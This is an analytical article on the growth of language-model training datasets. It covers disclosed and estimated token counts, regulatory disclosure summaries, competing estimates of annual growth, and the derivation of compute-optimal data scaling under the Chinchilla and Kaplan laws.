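The choice of which tokens to count matters more when a model starts from an older one. AgentWiki gives 15 trillion mixed text and image tokens for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026. But Moonshot built K2.5 by continuing to train Kimi K2, which had already been trained on 15.5 trillion tokens according to *Kimi K2* (2025), so the total was about 30 trillion. Yandex's previous model is a more extreme case, since the company started from a Qwen3 model and added several trillion tokens of its own. Counting only the added tokens would leave out the 36 trillion that Alibaba had already used.

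Some open-weight developers have stopped giving totals, or give them late. The launch post for Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) gives a parameter count of 2.8 trillion, nearly three times K2's, but no token count. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists every training data entry for Mistral Large 3 as "Undisclosed". Mistral (2025) has since replaced that model with Mistral Large 4, for which it does not appear to have published a total either. The latest GLM and Qwen models in the table, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3, are from 2025. Both families have newer members, including GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) cites.

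### Estimating an undisclosed count

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count (N) but not its training token count (D), outsiders can estimate D from the training compute (C) using the formula C ≈ 6ND, as Epoch AI probably did for Mistral Large 2. This estimate counts a token each time it is used in training, so it can be far larger than the dataset.

The method gives its strangest result for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. OpenAI said only that the training text ran to trillions of tokens. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion, more than three times the highest disclosed count, and 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The two models have about 5.1 and 3.6 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI's compute estimates give

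$$\frac{4.9 \times 10^{24}}{6 \times 5.1 \times 10^{9}} \approx 160 \text{ trillion}, \qquad \frac{5.5 \times 10^{23}}{6 \times 3.6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 25 \text{ trillion}$$

Both results are within about ten percent of the listed figures, so Epoch AI very likely derived those figures this way. The same division reproduces the token counts for Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 almost exactly, but this does not test the method, because the compute figures for those models probably came from their disclosed token counts.

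The compute figure for gpt-oss-120b is itself an estimate. OpenAI disclosed that training took 2.1 million processor-hours on NVIDIA H100s. If Epoch AI started from those hours, its compute figure implies that each processor performed about 650 trillion useful operations a second, which seems too fast. DeepSeek's published hours and tokens for DeepSeek-V3 work out at about 340 trillion on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. Meta's figures for Llama 4 Scout work out at about 230 trillion on the H100. In 2.1 million hours, gpt-oss-120b could train on about 85 trillion tokens at DeepSeek's speed, or about 56 trillion at Meta's.

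Even these estimates may be too high, because models with few active parameters tend to use processors less efficiently, and some of the hours may have gone to reinforcement learning after pretraining, when a model attempts tasks and is trained on the results. If half the hours went to reinforcement learning, the two estimates would fall to 42 and 28 trillion tokens, both within the range of other developers' totals.

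The smaller model gives another reason to doubt the 150 trillion figure. OpenAI said that gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer training hours. It has 70 percent as many active parameters as the larger model, so it should have needed about 70 percent as many hours if both had processed the same text at the same processor speed. Either the larger model processed six times as many tokens, or OpenAI trained the two in different ways that the formula does not capture. The 150 trillion figure is best treated as an upper bound on tokens processed, and it gives very little information about the number of distinct tokens. A growth curve that included it as a dataset size would end at four times Qwen3's total because of one assumption about processor speed.

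### GPT-4 and PaLM 2

OpenAI disclosed neither the parameter count nor the training compute for GPT-4, so the formula can't be applied. Epoch AI lists a dataset size of 4.9 trillion and training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures match a July 2023 article in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, which relied on unnamed sources. The article described a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active, trained on 13 trillion tokens, including a second pass over most of the text.

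Multiplying 6 by 280 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's compute figure. The 13 trillion tokens include a second pass over the data, so the dataset has 6.5 trillion distinct tokens, or about 4.9 trillion words at 0.75 words per token. The listed dataset size is therefore probably in words.

The agreement between these numbers is weak evidence that they are correct, since they all seem to come from one article that OpenAI has never confirmed. If the compute were right but all 1.8 trillion parameters were active, the same formula would give only 1.9 trillion tokens. Still, a model that finished training in 2022 could plausibly have seen 13 trillion tokens, given that Meta reached 15 trillion with Llama 3 less than two years later. The estimate suggests that OpenAI was using far more tokens than other developers had disclosed at the time, when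 LLaMA's 1.4 trillion was a large count, but it is too imprecise to show how many more.

The figure for PaLM 2, which Google released in May 2023, also comes from a leak. CNBC saw internal documents that gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI lists as 2.7 trillion words. This estimate is probably more reliable than the one for GPT-4, because company documents are better evidence than unnamed sources.

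### What closed developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides three size ranges for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of ten thousand. When estimating size, developers may also exclude datasets that are still growing.

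OpenAI selected the highest size category in its December 2025 filing for GPT-5.2 and again in its April 2026 filing for GPT-5.5. The filings therefore don't show whether GPT-5.5 was trained on the same text as GPT-5.2 or on twice as much.

Kieran Maynard, who maintains a dataset of the summaries, compared eleven of them and found six in the top range and five in the middle. The top range includes Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model of three billion parameters, which Maynard identifies as SmolLM3. Its developer, Hugging Face, reports about 11 trillion tokens. Meta's Muse Spark is also in the top range, while Maynard puts Microsoft's Phi-4 models in the middle one. According to the filings, the closed models' text datasets cannot be much smaller than Llama 3's, but could be any amount larger.

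Many models have no summary of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI and Google for releasing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, has since found 80 summaries but none for another 46 models. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

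A similar California law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose the number of data points in a training dataset, as well as their sources and types. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted documents when the law took effect. Johnston argued in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the companies were not taking the law seriously and that Anthropic's document appeared to be written by a chatbot.

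Anthropic explains in general terms that it may remove repeated passages and convert the remaining characters to tokens, but it does not appear to have published a token count for any Claude model. Google gives counts for its open-weight Gemma models, including 14 trillion tokens for the largest version of Gemma 3 in 2025, but only a range for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI last gave an exact count for a leading model in 2020, for GPT-3.

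## The annual growth rate and why estimates of it differ

Published estimates of the annual growth in language model training datasets range from a factor of about 1.7 to 3.7. Over ten years, the lower rate would multiply dataset size by about 200 and the higher by about 480,000. Most of the estimates come from versions of the same Epoch AI database, and they differ mainly in the years and models they cover. The largest disclosed token counts grew about as fast as a middle estimate, 2.4 times a year, until April 2025 and have hardly risen since.

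### Fitting a rate

Growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of each dataset's size against the model's release date and measure the slope of the fitted line. With base-10 logarithms, the slope is in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

For example, GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, whose logarithm is 11.48, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, whose logarithm is 13.18. Their release dates, in May 2020 and April 2024, are 3.89 years apart, so the slope is

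$$\frac{13.18 - 11.48}{3.89} \approx 0.44 \text{ OOM a year}$$

Growth of 0.44 orders of magnitude a year multiplies token counts by about 2.7 each year, doubling them about every eight months.

More than two models rarely lie on one line, so researchers use linear regression, which finds the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. If model i has release date tᵢ and log size yᵢ, and bars mark averages, the slope is

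$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

One unusual model can greatly change the result in a small sample. In the same month as GPT-3, researchers at Northeastern University in China released NAS+ESS, a small language model trained on about 930,000 words. Adding it to the example of GPT-3 and Llama 3 raises the slope from 0.44 to 1.15 OOM a year, or from 2.7x to 14x annual growth.

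Researchers usually publish a confidence interval with the slope. It shows how much the slope might vary given the scatter of the points around the line, but not how much it would change if they chose different models or if growth did not follow a straight line.

### The published estimates

The lowest estimate is from the 2022 version of the paper by Villalobos and colleagues. They gave a doubling time of 15.8 months, which is growth of 0.23 OOM, or 69 percent, a year. The interval was 11.2 to 20.9 months, and they summarised the result as growth of more than 50 percent a year. Their small sample of 79 language systems went back to 1990.

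The 2024 version estimates growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 2.4 times, based on about 80 language models released between 2010 and 2024. The 95 percent interval is 0.27 to 0.48 OOM (1.9 to 3.0 times). Epoch AI later published a rate of 3.7 times a year, alongside a table of models up to August 2025. That rate equals 0.57 OOM a year, which is above the 2024 interval.

Other publications give rates between these two. *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives a doubling time of eight months. The investment firm BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data from May 2025 and gives growth of 260 percent a year, or 3.6 times as much each year.

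| Source | Models from | Rate as published | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 version | 1990–2022 | Doubling every 15.8 months | 1.7 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 version | 2010–2024 | 0.38 OOM a year | 2.4 |
| Stanford HAI | not given | Doubling every 8 months | 2.8 |
| BOND | about 2010–2025 | +260% a year | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI | 2010–2025 | 3.7 times a year | 3.7 |

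### Period and choice of models

Epoch AI's table gives sizes for 199 models, which is enough to reproduce its rate. A regression line through all of them has a slope of 0.56 OOM, or 3.7 times a year, so Epoch AI very likely fitted the whole table without weighting or further selection. Fits to parts of the table give very different rates:

| Models included | Number | OOM per year | Factor per year |
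|---|---|---|---|
| All | 199 | 0.56 | 3.7 |
| 2010–2019 only | 79 | 0.23 | 1.7 |
| 2020–2025 only | 120 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| All except those on three standard benchmarks | 160 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Datasets over 100 million only | 139 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| Datasets over 100 million, 2020–2025 only | 106 | 0.58 | 3.8 |

The difference in period alone explains much of the disagreement. Training datasets grew by a factor of 1.7 a year among models from before 2020, which matches the 2022 estimate, and by a factor of 6 a year among later models. The 2022 estimate therefore described past growth reasonably well but was a poor guide to the next three years.

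The small academic models matter almost as much. Thirty-nine of the 199 entries list about 0.9 million, 2 million or 100 million words, which match the sizes of the Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. These are fixed benchmarks for comparing designs, so researchers had no reason to use more text. Their models qualified for the database because Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* counts a model as notable if it beats the best previous result on a recognised benchmark.

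The last of the 39 is from June 2022, so they lower only the early part of the line, which makes it steeper. Without them, the growth rate falls from 3.7x to 3.2x a year.

Removing datasets of 100 million words or fewer lowers the rate to 2.3, close to the 2024 estimate of 2.4, whose sample probably contained fewer of the small models. But a cut-off by size lowers the rate too much, because it removes the low points from the early years, when neural models were normally trained on a few million words, and almost nothing from later years. For developers who were trying to use a lot of text, the long-run rate is probably between 2.3 and 3.2.

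The typical dataset has also grown much faster than the largest one. The median in the table rose from 2 million words in 2017 to 7.6 trillion in 2024, a factor of about 9 a year, while the largest of each year rose from 130 billion to 18 trillion, a factor of about 2 a year. The record grew more slowly over a longer period, by a factor of 1.8 a year between January 2014 and April 2025. It rose from the 42 billion words used by Stanford's GloVe, a system for turning words into lists of numbers, to Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. The 3.7 figure describes neither the typical dataset nor the record, so it is unsuitable for predicting when the largest dataset will reach a given size.

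Comparing medians across years can mislead when the mix of models changes. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition between countries, reports that the median dataset of notable AI models grew 91-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 2.1-fold from 2024 to 2025. Its 2023 median is 77 billion, compared with 1.6 trillion for the language models in Epoch AI's table. The paper covers notable models of all kinds, so its 2023 sample probably included many image models and other systems with much smaller counts. The median for the language models in Epoch AI's table grew 4.8-fold and 2.6-fold over the same two periods.

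### Words, tokens and other units

*Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* sets out Epoch AI's rules for expressing dataset size in words. It counts each English token as 0.75 words and each Chinese token as one word. For file sizes, it assumes 200 million English words per gigabyte. It describes many of these factors as guesses and aims only for the right order of magnitude.

The published table applies the rules inconsistently, which is why its two Llama 2 entries differ. Under the rules, GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text is 8 billion words, but the table lists 11 billion, the equivalent number of tokens. The table lists 9 trillion for DBRX, a 2024 model from the company Databricks, but Villalobos and colleagues give 12 trillion tokens. Its figure for Qwen3, 36 trillion, is the developer's own token count, unconverted.

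Publications that reuse the data also use different units. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) gives the unit for language as words in one place and as individual tokens in another. BOND labels its chart in words, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses tokens.

Errors in converting between words and tokens have little effect on the long-run growth rate. A wrong conversion changes a dataset's recorded size by a third, or 0.125 orders of magnitude, while the sizes in the table span more than ten orders of magnitude. In the worst case, every model before the sample's average date, in mid-2020, would be recorded in words and every later one in tokens. Correcting that would lower the rate from 3.7 to 3.5 times a year. Over a single year, however, the same mistake could make real growth of 2.4 times look like 3.2 or 1.8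 times.

Some entries use units that differ by much more. The document on measuring dataset size recommends counting words for translation systems in one place and sentence pairs in another. It lists the training text for RNNsearch, a 2014 translation model, as 36 million sentence pairs, but the table has 350 million, which is the number of words. For five models that learn from captioned images, including OpenAI's CLIP, the table seems to count image–caption pairs. Leaving those five out changes the growth rate by about one percent.

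Errors in individual entries can be even larger. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes its most reliable records as accurate to within a factor of 3, and its least reliable to within a factor of 30. Such errors have little effect on the growth rate if they fall equally in both directions and in all years, because they add scatter without changing the slope of the fitted line. Even the doubtful 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, the highest figure in the table, raises the rate by less than one percent. The choice of models is a much bigger problem than errors in their token counts.

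### The trend and the totals since 2024

Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 can be used to test the two main estimates of annual growth. At 2.4 times a year, datasets would reach 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, the size Alibaba reported for Qwen3 that month. At 3.7 times a year, they would reach 56 trillion, a size no developer disclosed.

A year later, growth of 2.4 times a year implies 86 trillion tokens, and growth of 3.7 times a year implies 205 trillion. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* was trained on 33 trillion, which is growth of only about 1.5 times a year since Llama 3. Even the bottom of the 2024 interval, 1.9 times a year, implies 52 trillion, more than Inkling's mixed-media total of 45 trillion.

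This test is unfavorable to the 3.7 rate because Llama 3 was far above the trend line that the rate comes from. The line is at only 1.2 trillion tokens in April 2024 and about 16 trillion in April 2026. Most developers that disclosed a total in 2026 reported between 15 and 20 trillion, so the line is close to the typical new model's total, although it is much too low for 2024. It reaches 36 trillion in December 2026 and about 130 trillion a year later. If disclosed totals stay at their current level, they will be well below the line in 2027.

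The change of pace is clearer in the medians. The median language model dataset had 7.6 trillion tokens in 2024 and about 20 trillion in 2025, or 16 trillion without the two estimates for gpt-oss. The median of the five text-only totals disclosed in 2026 and listed earlier is 17.5 trillion. Five models are a small sample, but they come from the United States, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, and only DeepSeek's total exceeds 20 trillion.

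### Explanations for the shortfall

Dataset growth may have slowed. Epoch AI warned in 2022 that projecting the historical trend would probably mislead, because an abnormally large increase in computing power had supported that trend. Villalobos and colleagues also expected growth to slow eventually, but their projection from computing power stayed close to the historical trend until about 2030. A slowdown in 2025 would therefore be several years earlier than they projected.

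A shortage of computing power is an unlikely cause, at least for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models is still growing fivefold each year. That growth alone is enough to roughly double the size of compute-optimal datasets each year. The dashboard no longer gives a growth rate for datasets.

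The datasets of closed models may also have kept growing without appearing in published data, because their developers do not disclose token counts. Stanford HAI describes its recent data on dataset size as incomplete for this reason, and Villalobos and colleagues had already omitted GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra in 2024. They used training compute to estimate about 13 trillion tokens for such models, assuming 20 tokens per parameter, and expected the true figures to be within a factor of ten of the largest disclosed datasets.

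Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones in capability. In four months, token counts grow by a factor of 1.3 at the lower rate and 1.5 at the higher one. If closed developers had the same four-month lead in data, they would be using 44 to 51 trillion tokens, far short of 86 trillion.

Capability is an indirect measure of data, though, because two developers can reach the same level with very different amounts of text. A large gap has also gone undisclosed before, since the leaked total for GPT-4 is about nine times LLaMA's. A closed model trained on 86 trillion tokens in April 2026 would have used only 2.6 times as many as DeepSeek's.

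A third explanation is that developers now get more from other stages of training and from better text. DeepSeek's results illustrate the gains from other stages. On Apex, a set of hard mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores from 0.4 percent in one mode to 38.3 percent in the mode that allows the most reasoning before an answer. All the modes use the same pretrained model, so additional pretraining text cannot explain the difference.

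Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B as an example of what better text can do. It reports that this open model, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, and it attributes this to the removal of duplicates and low-quality text. That probably overstates the effect of the data, since the model also had reasoning training after pretraining, which the "Think" in its name refers to.

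Both examples show how a developer could keep its token count at 15 or 20 trillion and still release a much better model, though neither proves that developers held back on pretraining data to spend more elsewhere. For open-weight models, a slowdown of this kind seems the most likely explanation, because the totals are public and the models have kept improving. For closed models, the evidence is compatible with anything from no growth since 2024 to growth at the old rate.

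## Why compute-optimal data grows as the square root of compute

Developers can spend additional computing power on a larger model, more text or both. Experiments since 2022 have shown that the loss is lowest when model size and token count grow at about the same rate, so 100 times the compute requires about 10 times the tokens. Training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold each year, which alone would multiply compute-optimal datasets by about 2.2 each year under this rule. A rule from 2020 recommended much slower data growth, and developers who followed it trained their largest models on about 300 billion tokens for nearly two years.

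### The three terms of the loss

The square root comes from a formula for the loss that a model reaches at the end of pretraining. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, proposed

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens seen. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters (the size penalty), and B/D^β is the extra loss from having seen a limited amount of text (the data penalty). A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. With an exponent of 0.35, ten times as many parameters cut the size penalty by 55 percent.

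Researchers find the five constants by experiment. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and choose the values that best reproduce the losses. For DeepMind's experiments, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values the formula can compare different ways of spending 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the training budget of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher:

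| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.015 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.081 | 0.076 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |

The largest of these models is the size of Gopher. Its size penalty is small, but it is trained on so little text that its total loss is higher than that of a model a quarter as large. The totals look close because E, which training cannot reduce, makes up at least 90 percent of each.

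### Deriving the square root

For a fixed amount of compute, the equation C = 6ND means that choosing D also settles N, which must equal C/6D. Putting that into the formula leaves a loss that depends on D alone:

$$L = E + A\left(\frac{6D}{C}\right)^{\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As D rises, the size penalty grows, because more tokens leave less compute for parameters, and the data penalty shrinks. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to D is zero:

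$$\alpha A \left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^{\alpha} D^{\alpha - 1} = \beta B\, D^{-\beta - 1}$$

Multiplying both sides by D and putting N back in gives a simpler condition:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the optimum, then, the size penalty times its exponent equals the data penalty times its exponent. If α and β are nearly equal, so are the two penalties, as in the row for 70 billion parameters. Solving for D gives

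$$D = \left(\frac{\beta B}{\alpha A}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The bracketed term containing A and B is constant, so D grows in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). By the same steps, N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). The two exponents add up to 1 because the product of N and D must grow in proportion to C.

If α equals β, each exponent is one half, and both data and parameters grow as the square root of compute, so the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. If α were larger than β, the size penalty would shrink faster than the data penalty, and the optimum would shift towards more data as budgets grew. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a data exponent of 0.348/0.714, or 0.49. With these constants, the optimum for Gopher's budget is 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens.

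The algebra does not require α and β to be close, so the square root is an experimental result. The first large set of experiments gave a very different exponent.

### Kaplan's rule

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be more than five times as large and trained on less than twice as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens would go into larger batches. They estimated that the number of training steps should grow as C^0.03, so even a billionfold increase in compute would not quite double the number of steps.

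"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended training very large models and stopping long before the loss levelled off. Under this rule, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by a factor of about eight for every hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the later and larger Megatron-Turing NLG had 0.5.

### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the optimum in three ways:

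| Method | Procedure | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | Train each model size for four different lengths, then find the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | Train many sizes at each of nine budgets, then fit a parabola to find the best size for each budget | 0.51 |
| Loss formula | Fit the five constants to all the final losses, then minimise | 0.54 |

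Every method indicated that Gopher was far too large for its compute budget. Estimates of the best size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind tested the upper end by training Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects.

This was a demanding test because Gopher's compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, but it compared only two large models. It showed that Gopher had too many parameters for its compute. An optimal size of either 40 or 70 billion parameters would have implied this, so the test couldn't distinguish an exponent of 0.50 from one of 0.54. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size grew a little more slowly at their highest budgets than a power law would predict. If that continues, the optimum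 for very large runs has fewer parameters and more tokens than the square-root rule gives.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues' results were skewed by the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training (the warmup) and lower it towards the end (the decay). Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. Runs shorter than this therefore stopped while the learning rate was still high, which raised their final loss and could have made small amounts of data look less useful than they were.

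Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's setup with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one feature after another. On web text from RefinedWeb, the results were:

| Setup | Data exponent | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
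|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.17 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.29 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.40 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the decay to the length of each run | 0.43 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Learning-rate decay made little difference, and the final setup reached an exponent of 0.50 without it. The other corrections mattered more, and all of them mainly affect small models. The last layer, which assigns a probability to each entry in the vocabulary, accounts for a large share of a small model's computation but only a minor share of a large model's. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire optimal training run for some of the smallest models. At a batch size of half a million tokens, the optimal runs for small models lasted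 only a few hundred steps.

The reproduction starts with a data exponent of 0.17, rather than Kaplan's published 0.27, because Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted theirs for batch size. Their unadjusted exponent was 0.12.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attribute most of the difference between the two laws to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out embeddings when counting parameters. Embeddings make up half the parameters in a model with about 20 million. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula as true, simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used, and left out the embeddings. A power law fitted to the simulated results gave a data exponent of 0.22 to 0.26, depending on the constants, close to Kaplan's 0.27. They also trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.51, while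 leaving out the embeddings gave 0.26.

The two explanations give different weight to parameter counting, partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted figure of 0.27, while Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted one. In both explanations, Kaplan's result came from distortions that fade as models grow. Extrapolating a line fitted to small models carried those distortions into forecasts for models a hundred times larger.

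### The refit of 2024

The exponent of 0.54 from DeepMind's loss formula is close to the other two estimates, but the formula's constants give a different optimum. For Gopher's compute budget, that optimum is 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 60 tokens per parameter, three times the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they checked the fit using a chart from the paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour, which gave them 240 usable models. Their own fit matched these data much better than the published constants did, and it implied about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with DeepMind's other two methods.

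The published margins of error were also suspiciously narrow. DeepMind gave a range of 0.542 to 0.543 for the data exponent, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. A lead author of the Chinchilla paper later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the models instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the published formula even less accurate.

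In the refit, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.02, so the data exponent probably lies between 0.45 and 0.52. That range includes 0.5 and excludes Kaplan's 0.27 by a wide margin.

### From compute to tokens

With a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20 and the compute equation becomes C = 6D²/20. Rearranged, that is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

For Chinchilla's 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 20C/6 is 1.93 × 10²⁴, and its square root is about 1.4 trillion tokens. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives the general form, with any ratio M in place of the 20. Because M is under the square root, an error in the ratio changes the token count less than proportionally. If the true optimum were 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20, D would be 41 percent higher.

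| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3.15 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 1.0 trillion | 51 billion |
| 10²⁵ | 5.8 trillion | 290 billion |
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 910 billion |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 2.9 trillion |

According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Compute-optimal datasets therefore grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year (0.35 orders of magnitude). With an exponent of 0.54 instead of 0.5, the yearly factor would be 2.4, and with Kaplan's 0.27 it would be 1.5. Over five years, the dataset would grow 56-fold under the square-root rule and 9-fold under Kaplan's.

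Meta fitted its own scaling law before training Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fixed-budget experiments between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, which gave a data exponent of about 0.53. To choose the model's size, Meta extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the budget of its largest experiment. It trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. For the same compute, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have given 11 trillion tokens and 560 billion parameters. The slightly higher exponent explains only part of the gap, since it would raise the ratio from 20 at Chinchilla's budget to about 26 at Meta's. Differences in text, tokenizer and training method probably explain the rest, so 20 is better treated as DeepMind's result for its own setup than as a general rule.

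The calculated 2.2 times a year is close to the measured long-run rate of 2.4, but developers did not always follow the optimum. Llama 3 70B was trained on 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3, an increase the formula splits into three factors. The first is 4.5, from using 20 times the compute. The second is 3.4, from correcting GPT-3's shortfall, since it had used less than a third of the optimal data for its compute budget. The remaining 3.3 comes from Meta's decision to train past the compute-optimal point. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a given training budget, and a developer may have other costs in mind.

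Part of the fast growth between 2022 and 2024 came from correcting Kaplan's rule, which could happen only once. Growth in compute is a lasting source of demand for data. Epoch AI estimates that compute has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020, which multiplies the optimal dataset by 100. If GPT-3 is a fair starting point, a frontier run today would need about 100 trillion tokens to be compute-optimal, more than twice the highest disclosed total of any kind. Either some closed developers are using far more text than anyone has disclosed, or they are using the compute in their largest runs for something else, such as larger models or reinforcement learning.

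### Data quality and mixture-of-experts models

Better text lowers the optimal amount of data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by DeepSeek, which found that data and parameters should still grow roughly in proportion but that higher-quality text favours fewer tokens per parameter. The loss formula shows how this could work. If filtering made every token worth two of the old ones and the exponents were equal, the best ratio would fall from 20 tokens per parameter to 10. The best token count for a given compute budget would fall by 29 percent, because using some of that compute for a larger model would reduce the loss more.

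Mixture-of-experts models probably move the optimum the other way, because their inactive parameters help lower the loss without adding to the training compute. If each active parameter were worth four parameters of a dense model, for example, the best token count for a given budget would double and the number of active parameters would halve, giving about 80 tokens per active parameter. This may partly explain why Kimi K2's token count looks extreme relative to its active parameters (484 tokens each) but ordinary relative to its total parameters (15.5 tokens each). How much an inactive parameter is worth depends on the model's design, so no single ratio can replace 20 for all mixture-of-experts models.

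A one-time change in text quality or model sparsity makes the optimal dataset larger or smaller but doesn't change how it grows with compute. The growth rate would change only if text kept getting better, or models kept getting sparser, year after year.

### Extrapolating from small models

Developers who fit their own scaling laws often train all their small models at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that such experiments can barely locate the optimum. If every model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the exponents are nearly equal, the size penalty and the data penalty shrink together as the models get larger. Developers can then measure the sum of the penalties but not how much each contributes.

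The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters depends entirely on that split. With both exponents at 0.35, if the split is even at 20 tokens per parameter, then 20 is the best ratio. If the data penalty made up 70 percent of the sum at that ratio, the best ratio would be about 225, and if it made up 30 percent, about 1.8. All three cases would fit the same measurements equally well.

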